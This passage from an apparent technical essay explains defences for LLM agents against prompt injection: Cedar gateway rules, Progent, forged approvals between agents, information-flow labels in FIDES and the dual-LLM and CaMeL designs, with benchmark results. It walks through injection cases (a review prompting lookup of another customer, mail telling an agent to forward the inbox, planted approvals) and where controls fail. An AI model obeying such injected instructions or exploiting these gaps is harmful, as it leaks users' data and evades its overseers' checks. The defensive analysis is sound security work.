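An engine with no rules therefore refuses everything, the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The order of the rules doesn't matter. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $500 and another forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. A $200 refund on a 100-day-old order matches both, and the engine refuses it whichever rule it reads first.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so every evaluation finishes and the same request always gets the same answer. These restrictions also bring the rules close to meeting Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

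The engine also affects which tools the model sees. When the agent asks for the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. This mainly keeps the model from proposing calls that cannot succeed. An injected instruction could still supply a hidden tool's name, and the protection then comes from the engine refusing the call. AWS's claim that hiding tools removes a whole class of risk, since a model cannot call a tool it does not know exists, therefore seems a little strong.

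### One request, from model output to decision

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and customer 1042 has logged in to ask about a delivery. One of the agent's tools returns a customer's record when given a customer number. The shop wants to be sure that the agent never looks up one customer while serving another. This Cedar rule does that:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
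  action == AgentCore::Action::"RecordsTool___get_customer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.customerId == principal.getTag("customer_id")
};
```

The part in round brackets limits the rule to logged-in users, one tool and one gateway. The condition requires the login to include a customer number and the tool call to contain the same number. If no other rule permits this tool, the engine refuses every other lookup.

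AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway turns a tool call into something the engine can evaluate. For the shop, the steps are:

1. The customer logs in, and the shop's identity service issues a signed token. The token lists facts about the user, known as claims, and one of them gives the customer number as 1042.
2. The agent reads a product review that contains an injected instruction. The model outputs a call to `get_customer` with the number 2077.
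3. The orchestrator sends the call to the gateway together with the customer's token.
4. The gateway builds an authorisation request. It takes the principal from the token and attaches the other claims as tags. It takes the action from the tool's name and the context from the arguments.
5. The engine compares 2077 with 1042. The permit rule does not match, so it refuses.
6. The gateway returns an error and never contacts the records tool.

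The comparison protects the other customer because the model controls only one of the two numbers. It chose 2077 and could have chosen any other number, but 1042 comes from a token signed by the identity service, and the model has no key to forge one. A rule that compared two arguments written by the model would protect nobody, since a deceived model could fill in both.

A rule can still limit an argument effectively if that argument determines what the tool does. If a refund tool pays exactly the amount in the call, a rule that permits only amounts under $500 keeps each payment below that limit. An argument that only describes something is less reliable. One of AWS's sample rules permits a bulk discount unless the list of product types in the call includes limited editions. A model could omit limited editions from the list, and the discount would go through unless the tool checked the products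 itself.

The rule for customer records works only if the orchestrator attaches the right customer's token, which requires care when one agent serves many people at once. The gateway must also use login tokens. As AWS's *Schema constraints* explains, a gateway that identifies callers by their AWS account permissions has no claims for a rule to compare.

The tool must return only the record specified in the call. An ordinary Cedar condition can refer to a tool's inputs but not its output, so the engine cannot detect whether the record for 1042 also contains a neighbour's address. AWS gives the example of an agent that queries a clinical database. The agent has permission to use the tool and the gateway logs the call, but nothing checks access to the individual patient records. If a tool accepts free-text searches, the database needs to perform that check, because comparing arguments cannot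 determine which records a search will return.

### Checking the rules themselves

A program called Cedar Analysis translates rules into logical formulas and proves statements about every possible request. It can detect conditions that no request can satisfy, such as requiring a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, and conditions that are always true, such as permitting a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100. If it finds such an error when a developer attaches rules to a gateway, the operation fails with an explanation.

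Another of AWS's examples shows why people miss these errors. A rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the product is a limited edition. Somebody edits the exception so that it applies only if the product is a limited edition and the quantity is over 200. The edit adds a condition, so it looks stricter. With q for the quantity and L for "limited edition", the rule changes as follows:

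before: q ≥ 50 and not L

after: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

The new version also permits limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. Cedar Analysis compares the two versions and reports that the second is more permissive. Test orders would reveal the change only if they included a limited-edition order of that size.

The analysis cannot establish that a rule says what the company meant. This matters most when a model drafts the rules, which AgentCore also offers. An administrator describes a policy in plain English, a model translates it, and software checks that the result refers to real tools and contains no logical errors. Suppose the administrator writes that logged-in customers can look up customer records, and the model produces the shop's rule without its last comparison:

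```
when { principal.hasTag("customer_id") };
```

This policy lets customer 1042 read every record in the shop, even though it is valid Cedar and not contradictory. It is also not always true, since it denies access to anyone whose login has no customer number.

AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* tells customers to review generated rules and test them in log-only mode before using them in production. In this mode, the engine records its decisions without blocking anything. Log-only mode might not reveal this mistake, because the faulty rule and the correct one produce the same decisions as long as customers ask only about themselves. To expose the mistake, the reviewer has to send a request that the engine should refuse, such as customer 1042 asking for record 2077.

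### Writing new rules for each task

The shop's rules can stay the same for months because its agent does the same job for every customer. Alex's assistant does a different task each time, and rules loose enough to cover all of them would permit many attacks on any one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that gives each task its own rules. Like AgentCore Policy, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and its forbid rules override its allow rules. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

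In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list says to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a deceived model might also propose allowing the tool for sending mail.

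Progent tests each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could make a logical formula true. Let A(P) be the set of calls that rules P allow. The solver checks whether the new rules P′ satisfy

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that they allow nothing the old rules refused. If they do, Progent adopts them automatically. If they allow anything new, they need approval. Between approvals the set of allowed calls can only shrink, whatever either model outputs, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The approver still has a difficult job. The request to add Slack and the request to add outgoing mail both originate in emails the agent has read, and only the first serves the user.

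Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both.

Those headline figures do not measure the guarantee. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically, which removes the confinement. The figures show instead how well GPT-4o wrote rules while reading text that might be hostile. Other settings on AgentDojo are more informative about the design:

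| How Progent handled its rules | Attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First rules stay fixed for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Rules change, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. On ASB, most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers believe a person would also have trouble telling the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to 0%.

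*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write. It adds that hostile text in a tool result could lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver detects such a relaxation, but detection only helps if the approver rejects it.

### Forged approvals between agents

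Some pipelines have one agent review a request before a more powerful agent acts on it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the approval is false. In the pipeline tested, a Supervisor made of ordinary code passes each task to a Researcher, which gathers information, and then to a Validator, which reviews the request. An Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email headers. Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 24 of which were unsafe to run.

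In the main attack, hostile code took the Validator's place and approved everything. The Executor had two possible defences. The first was a signed token for each approval, which named the task and the data it covered and worked only once. The signature was a short code computed from the token's contents and a secret signing key, so nobody without the key could produce a valid one. The second was a policy check, a separate program that checked whether the policy permitted the action and did not rely on the Validator's approval. The researchers assumed that the attacker had also stolen the signing key.

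| What the Executor checked | Unsafe tasks that ran |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The results for a single defence come from one run of the 60 tasks, and the other two from three runs each. The token made no difference because an attacker with the key can sign a valid one. A signature shows who issued an approval, but the approval may still be for something the policy prohibits. Safin and colleagues expect tokens to prevent forged and reused approvals when the attacker lacks the key, but they did not test this. Likewise, the shop's login token identifies the customer only as long as the agent cannot reach the signing key.

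In the main experiment, Safin and colleagues used a copy of their grading labels as the policy. They caution that the 0% therefore shows only that the program enforced the policy it was given, not that it could identify unsafe actions by itself. They repeated the test with a list of permitted actions and data, written by hand without using the labels, and again no unsafe task ran. This makes a circular result less likely, but it does not show that the list was right, because the same group wrote both the list and the tasks.

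A second attack planted a fabricated approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. The Validator approved no unsafe tasks, even with the Executor's checks off. But the fake approval also led it to reject 59.3% of the safe tasks with the checks off and 49.1% with them on, a difference that the researchers attribute to chance variation in the model. The checks could not prevent these rejections because an enforcement layer only blocks actions and cannot restore a task that a model has already rejected.

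An extra model call that removed claims of approval from the text reduced these wrongful rejections to 7.4%. With that text gone, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor blocked all of them because the policy check did not depend on the extra model.

### Calls that avoid the gateway

AgentCore Policy covers only the tool traffic that passes through the gateway, so it would miss a script that the agent writes and runs itself. Similarly, the version of Progent that users can add without changing the agent's code does not cover tools built into the agent. The network controls from the previous section have to close every route except the gateway.

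Rules on tool calls do not apply to the agent's final answer, so even a perfect set of them would miss a leak like EchoLeak. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks on text output.

### Classifier scores inside a rule

Since June 2026, AgentCore rules have also been able to use Bedrock Guardrails, a set of AWS classifiers for injected instructions, harmful content and personal data. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) emphasises that enforcement is consistent because the gateway applies the results outside the agent's code. The engine does apply a rule's threshold consistently, so a rule that refuses calls scoring above 0.2 will always refuse a call that scores 0.21. But the score is a learned model's estimate, so a rule that uses it has a failure rate.

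In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) sent the same violent Japanese sentence through a gateway four times. The gateway blocked it only three times, probably because the score fluctuated around the threshold.

Jinno's demonstration also contained a rule permitting every action, without which the engine would have refused normal requests too. In a real pipeline, combining such a rule with a classifier would be dangerous, because every call would be permitted by default and only the classifier could stop it. A developer can avoid this by first writing the exact rules as if the classifier did not exist, then using its scores only to refuse more calls. The gateway then runs only calls that the rules allow and the classifier does not flag, so a call outside the rules cannot run however badly the classifier performs.

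### A permitted read followed by a permitted send

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so rules that allow an agent to read the inbox and write to Marco also allow it to read the figures in the inbox and then leak them to Marco.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to earlier calls. Every Cedar rule remains valid in it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists a ban on contacting outsiders after touching confidential data among the rules that development teams want and Cedar cannot express. For Alex's assistant, such a rule could read:

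```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___send_mail",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-west-2:123456789012:gateway/office"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"MailTarget___read_inbox"::request{ eventResource: resource }
};
```

This adapts a pattern from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, in which using either of two tools blocks the other. Here, only reading the inbox needs to block sending mail, since mail sent before the inbox was read cannot contain anything from it.

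The word `request` in the last condition makes the rule match as soon as the gateway authorises the read. With `response` in its place, the rule would match only after the engine had recorded the result, shortly after the tool finishes, and a quick send could get through first. InfoQ describes a similar problem with a $5,000 limit on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third.

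The engine's memory is also limited. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history belongs to a session, that the caller supplies the session's ID, and that no rule can check history more than 24 hours old. A new ID starts an empty history. If the orchestrator carries the old context into a new session, the model still has Priya's figures, but the engine has no record that the model read them. The orchestrator therefore has to set the ID itself, where the model can't change it, and clear the context whenever the ID changes and before the 24 hours run out.

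Even routine maintenance can cause this problem. Adding or updating a history rule ends every open session, and AWS tells customers to start a new session and retry the request. If the orchestrator does that automatically and keeps the context, the request it retries could be the mail to Marco.

Cedar's automated analysis also does not work on rules about history, so a developer who adds one loses the proofs that would catch a contradictory or over-broad condition.

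The rule for Alex's assistant is also crude, since it blocks all mail once the assistant has looked at the inbox. The policy needs labels on the data itself to allow the reply about the meeting but block Priya's figures.

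## Labelling data and following it through the pipeline

Information-flow control uses labels on the data to decide which tool calls may run. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes it in three steps:

1. Each tool attaches a label to the data it returns, recording who may read the data and whether its source is trusted.
2. The orchestrator carries those labels over to anything derived from the data, such as a summary or a draft reply.
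3. Before each tool call, the enforcement layer compares the labels with the policy and allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Ordinary software does all three, so a deceived model cannot relabel Priya's figures as public.

### Ordering and combining labels

A draft reply often has several sources, so the software needs a rule for working out the reply's label from the labels of its sources. The rule starts from an ordering in which a ⊑ b means that label b is at least as restrictive as label a. The join of two labels, written a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Computer scientists call a set of labels with such an ordering a lattice.

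For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, so the join is the intersection:

R₁ ⊑ R₂ exactly when R₂ ⊆ R₁, and R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂.

Text derived from two documents may reveal something from either, so its readers need permission to read both.

The simplest integrity scheme has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. The join of two labels is untrusted if either label is. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer scheme in which the label lists everyone who could have written the data. The join is then the union of the two lists, because anyone on either list may have influenced the result.

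The ideas of labelling data by sensitivity and by reliability are both much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that retain information between requests, traces the first to the Bell–LaPadula model, which stops people from reading sensitive data without permission. The second comes from the Biba model, which stops unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

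An agent needs both, so each label is a pair, and the software joins the halves separately:

(trusted, {Alex, Priya}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Alex, Marco}) = (untrusted, {Alex}).

The result is the same whichever item the agent reads first. Reading more can only keep the label as it is or make it more restrictive.

### The reply to Marco

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya sent her figures only to Alex, so the readers of her message are {Alex, Priya}. The readers of Marco's message are {Alex, Marco}. The table shows who may read what the assistant writes next, depending on what is in its context.

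| Messages in the context | Permitted readers of the reply | Can it go to Marco automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Marco's only | {Alex, Marco} | Yes |
| Marco's and Priya's | {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex} | No |
| Marco's and Priya's, if Priya had copied Marco in | {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco} | Yes |

In the second row, the enforcement layer refuses the reply or asks Alex about it, because Marco is not in {Alex}. It would also stop a reply to Priya, because Marco's message was not addressed to her. In the third row, the assistant can send the reply without asking, because Marco already has everything the reply could reveal from the two messages.

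Once both messages are in the context, a reply that mentions only the date of the planning meeting has the same label as one that quotes the figures, because the calculation does not depend on what the reply contains. If the date comes from a calendar entry that only Alex may read, the reply can go only to Alex, even in the first and third rows. If the entry's label instead lists the meeting's invitees, including Marco, the reply can still be sent in those rows.

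A policy can also check both halves of a label together. Microsoft gives the example of a GitHub connector with all three parts of the lethal trifecta, where an instruction in a public issue (a bug report or request) could lead the agent to publish code from a private repository. The policy can forbid public posts whenever the context is both untrusted and private. An assistant that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can then continue without interruption.

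### How FIDES keeps the context usable

The simplest way to track labels is to keep a single label for the whole context and join it with the label of every tool result. This method would block the reply about the meeting. FIDES, the Microsoft design that enforces explicit secrecy, keeps data with restrictive labels out of the context until the agent needs it there.

Its planner, the part that chooses the next step, uses a language model that can work with the names of stored values without seeing the values. Suppose the developer treats senders' addresses as trusted and harmless to reveal, and Marco is on the invitation to the planning meeting. Answering him would then go as follows:

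1. Alex's request enters the context. FIDES normally labels the user's messages trusted and public.
2. The mail tool returns both messages, with a label on each field. The text of each message has a more restrictive label than the context, so FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The context's label does not change.
3. The planner asks a second model to draft an answer from Marco's text and the calendar entry. This quarantined model has no tools and sees only the question and the variables that the planner selected. FIDES puts its answer in a new variable and labels it with the join of its sources, which is (untrusted, {Alex, Marco}).
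4. The planner proposes a call that sends this variable to Marco. The orchestrator fills in the stored text together with its label.
5. The policy engine checks that Marco is among the permitted readers, and the mail goes out.

If the planner had also given Priya's message to the second model, the draft's label would have been (untrusted, {Alex}) and the check at step 5 would have failed. The assistant can answer Marco while Priya's message is in storage, which no rule based only on the sequence of calls would allow.

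An injected instruction in Marco's mail can still corrupt the draft, because the second model reads the mail. The draft might be empty or give the wrong date, but it cannot include Priya's figures, because the second model never receives them. A stricter policy could also require the mail's text to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send anything based on Marco's message.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from a hidden message before it can choose a step. For instance, Alex might ask the planner to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner can ask the second model whether any email does, restricting the output to yes or no. It then opens only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the second model extract the date and participants into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

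FIDES records the permitted type of an answer in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer carries less information than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can therefore let a single untrusted bit influence an action while refusing untrusted free text. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, though it still lets whoever wrote the email influence whether the event appears in the calendar. If the planner reads free text instead, its context takes on the text's label.

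### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks in four simulated environments: an office suite, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each task with every attack goal in the same environment. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks, averaged over the four environments.

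| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, checks on | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks off | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, checks on | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With the checks off, hiding text in variables prevented most attacks, but 21 succeeded because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, even against the basic agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete more tasks under them. FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

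Costa and colleagues also point out that, with checks off and both agents using o1, FIDES's task completion rate was only 6.3 points lower than the basic agent's. But the checks are the reason to use FIDES, and with them on, its completion rate was about 34 points lower than the basic agent's with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. A better model can recover only part of that loss, because more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do from data it has read, such as a file of instructions. If the file is untrusted, the policy blocks many of the resulting actions by design.

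The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer would not know in advance where the attacks will be. The researchers also inspected the successes that the benchmark reported and excluded some, including calls that the policy had blocked and actions that it permitted. Their rules for sending mail were looser than in the example above, because they also allowed any send that the planner chose in a trusted context.

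*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, argues that protected agents should be compared with agents that ask a person to approve every consequential action, as many real agents do, rather than with unprotected ones. A policy check can make most of those requests unnecessary. Running on GPT-5, a basic agent that asks for approval completed 35.1% of the tasks without needing any, while FIDES completed 57.1%. These percentages count every task equally, so they are not directly comparable with the table. The argument is persuasive for a developer who would otherwise ask for approval each time, but one who would otherwise rely on a classifier, as in Anthropic's auto mode, still has to accept the lost tasks.

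### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's products

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. The module is experimental and works only in Python. The announcement, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), follows an agent that sorts bug reports:

1. The agent reads a public report containing an injected instruction, and the context becomes untrusted.
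2. The deceived model reads a file of passwords. The framework allows this, but the context becomes private as well.
3. The model tries to post the passwords as a comment. The developer has declared that the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the call or asks for approval, depending on its settings.

The module has three confidentiality levels, "public", "private" and "user identity", whereas the example with Marco used sets of readers. These levels cannot distinguish Priya's data from Marco's. Both of their messages would be private, so a mail tool that accepts private data could send Priya's figures to Marco, and one that refuses private data could not be used to reply to either of them.

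Microsoft lists other limits. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes that text. The quarantined model can answer single questions but cannot hold a longer exchange. Each approval request covers a single call and does not show the user the full reasoning behind the label.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for data labels, which users must switch on. The agent keeps one label for the context, updates it after each tool result and attaches it to each new call. According to Microsoft, it applies policies to selected tools from GitHub's own server but does not yet cover all tools, and it does not support servers from other suppliers. Users who connect the agent to a company's mail server therefore cannot rely on the labels to protect what it reads there.

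GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, can attach labels to its results. A separate service enforces them, according to the labelling code's documentation as of May (pkg.go.dev, *ifc*, 2026). The labels have no effect if the agent's software ignores them.

The server labels material from a private repository "private", and the agent's software must look up who may read it when data is about to leave. The server treats files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them. This assumption can be wrong, since a collaborator may have copied in a stranger's code. The May version always treats issues as untrusted, but Microsoft describes issues in private repositories as trusted, so a developer needs to check the version in use.

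An empty search result can reveal something about private files, as with the search for Priya's revenue figure, but the server's rules label it "public" because it contains no repository data.

### Label creep

After the assistant opens one message from Priya and one from Marco, everything it writes is labelled for Alex alone. It cannot invite a third colleague to lunch without asking Alex, even though the invitation has nothing to do with either message. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) calls this label creep. Sensitive labels spread to everything the data contributes to, so the system can do less and less.

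In ordinary programs, software can often trace which inputs affect which outputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model. Any part of the context might have influenced any part of the output, so the safe assumption is that all of it did.

#### Keeping contexts separate

FIDES's variables are one remedy, but they make the agent slower and more expensive. Kolluri and colleagues estimated that, with GPT-4o, an average office task took about 4,300 input tokens (fragments of text) and cost 1.0 cent for a basic agent with label checks, compared with 8,600 tokens and 1.7 cents for FIDES. They had not tried to reduce token use or price.

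An agent can also delegate the reading. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the main agent can run a sub-agent in a separate compartment and receive its answer sealed under a label. The sub-agent may use tools, but the labels of what it has read limit its calls. The main agent's own label rises only if it opens the answer, but it cannot base its next step on the answer until it does.

Gregory and colleagues measured how far such separation can go, using a simulation without a language model. They divided random tasks of 20 tool calls among 5 to 20 agents, and any agent that received sensitive data kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. They then calculated the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

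The share of restricted calls fell when there were more agents and when a few of them held all the sensitive tools. Direct links between agents also reduced it, because data did not have to pass through other agents. When 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share was about five percentage points higher with everything sent through a central agent than with the ideal layout. But the developer has to monitor every link, and linking every pair of agents takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

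Label creep occurred even in the ideal layout, which had exactly the links the task needed, because a step that uses sensitive data produces sensitive output however the developer arranges the agents. The simulation counts restricted calls, not failed tasks, so it does not show how much work would be lost. Many of those calls might be permitted anyway.

#### Narrowing the labels

Another approach estimates which inputs influenced a response and drops the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the influential messages and regenerates the response from them alone. The omitted messages can then affect the response only through the choice of which messages to omit.

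*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. When it misses a flow, the data loses a necessary label and the policy check may let the data out, so the developer has a measured failure rate instead of a guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input. This would have the same weakness if the estimates could be too low.

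#### Planning around the policy

Kolluri and colleagues built their agent, Prudentia, on FIDES. They left the checks unchanged but let the model see the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. The model must also justify opening a variable before doing so. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without human approval.

| Model | FIDES | Prudentia |
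|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The extra instructions helped the three reasoning models but hurt GPT-4o. With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks without approval as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals (72.3%). With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about 3.9 cents per office task, more than twice as much as FIDES.

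Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential tool call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The user has to read the email carefully, though, because endorsing it also makes any injected instruction in it trusted.

Endorsement does not reduce label creep for confidentiality. Even if Alex vouched for every word of Priya's mail, Marco still would not be allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues gave Prudentia no equivalent request for loosening restrictions on private data. They prefer to ask about each call, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the situation.

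### When a tool supplies no label

Most tools return data without labels, so the developer has to get labels from elsewhere. For mail, Costa and colleagues treated the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. They note that this label is stricter than necessary if the message has been shared more widely. The label can also be too loose, because some recipients may have been sent information they should not have received. If a colleague pastes Priya's figures into a mail to the whole sales team, the label on that copy will list the whole team as permitted readers.

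Some companies already label their documents by sensitivity, and an agent pipeline can reuse those labels if it preserves them. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that without the right configuration, agents strip the labels from the content they process. Anything the assistant saves must also keep its label. If the assistant writes Priya's figures to a file without their label, a later task can read the file and send it to Marco without breaking any rule.

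For an unlabelled MCP tool, Microsoft suggests inferring labels from the tool's published description. Results are labelled untrusted if the tool draws on outside sources, and private if it requires a login. The software also assumes that everything in the request may reappear in the result. This labelling depends on the accuracy of the description, which comes from the tool's author. Microsoft also offers an open-source gateway that adds labels to existing tools, but someone has to specify the form of each tool's results, write a function that carries the labels through the tool and choose a policy. *APPA* (2026) lets developers annotate tools gradually, so a pipeline can enforce the labels it has while some tools still lack them.

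Integrity labels can rest on stronger evidence. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation or code from a known maintainer could justify a less restrictive label. A signature only establishes where the text came from, so the label still depends on whether that source deserves trust. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted if it passes an injection classifier, but they warn against relying too much on such detectors. An attacker who evades the classifier would get the document past every later integrity check.

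Unlabelled data gets a default label, but Microsoft's pages give different defaults for Agent Framework. According to the May announcement, the framework treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation lists the output of such tools as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because if an unlabelled tool reads payroll records, the framework will treat the salaries as safe to publish.

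Developers can change both defaults. In a pipeline with reader sets, the safest choice for Alex's assistant is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted, with Alex as the only reader. A forgotten label would then block a legitimate email, and Alex would probably notice and report it.

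## Planning the task before untrusted content is read

In FIDES, the planner can still read Marco's mail and be deceived by it, and then only the label check prevents a leak. In a stricter design, the planner must commit to every step before the pipeline reads anything a stranger could have written. Marco's text then cannot add a tool call, because the planner never reads it.

### The dual-LLM pattern

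In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the split that FIDES also uses, between a planner and a quarantined model without tools. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, stores untrusted text in variables and passes it only to the quarantined model. To summarise Alex's latest email, the privileged model has the quarantined model summarise $VAR1 (the email) and then has the controller display $VAR2 (the summary), without seeing the text of either. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's answer only when it must come from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them.

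Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complicated, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An injected instruction could also produce a summary that persuades Alex to paste encoded data into an attacker's website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, identifies another flaw in the pattern. Suppose the privileged model plans to send a document to an address that the quarantined model extracts from meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes cannot change the plan but can supply a different address. Willison accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) and described the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built to fix the flaw.

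### One request through CaMeL

In CaMeL, the planner writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. Every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they work like the labels in FIDES, not like Hardy's tokens. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

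Suppose Alex writes, "Send Priya the file she asked for in her last email." The planner sees that sentence and the descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It might write this program, adapted from an example in Willison's article:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Priya")
name = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which file does [email] ask for?", output_schema=str)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "What is Priya's address in [email]?", output_schema=EmailStr)
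file = get_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Your file", attachment=file)
```

In her email, Priya asks for the launch budget, which she and Alex are both allowed to read. Below her request, she quotes an old message from Marco that contains an injected instruction. It tells any assistant to forward the whole inbox, names the payroll table as the file Priya wants, and gives Marco's address as hers.

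The instruction to forward the inbox has no effect, because no step in the program forwards it and the quarantined model has no tools. Marco's text can still change `name` and `address`. Suppose the policy for sending mail requires that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

| File returned | Address returned | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Launch budget | Priya's | Allowed |
| Launch budget | Marco's | Refused, because Marco may not read the budget |
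| Payroll table | Priya's | Refused, because only Alex may read the table |
| Another file that Priya may read | Priya's | Allowed, and Priya receives the wrong file |

In the last row, the attack succeeds in disrupting the task, but nobody receives data they are not allowed to have.

A policy can also depend on where a value came from. In Willison's example, the interpreter requires confirmation before sending mail unless the user's settings already list the recipient as trusted. The planner could also avoid the problem by getting Priya's address from Alex's address book instead of from the email.

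This policy may also block the right file. People often ask for a file because they do not yet have access to it. If Alex had never shared the budget with Priya, the interpreter would block the email until somebody authorised the release.

CaMeL can also keep private data from the company that hosts the planner, because the planner receives Alex's request but not his mail. Extracting a file name is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on Alex's computer.

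Because the program exists before any tool runs, other software can check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* translates the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the steps it could take, and tests rules on every path. One of its rules is

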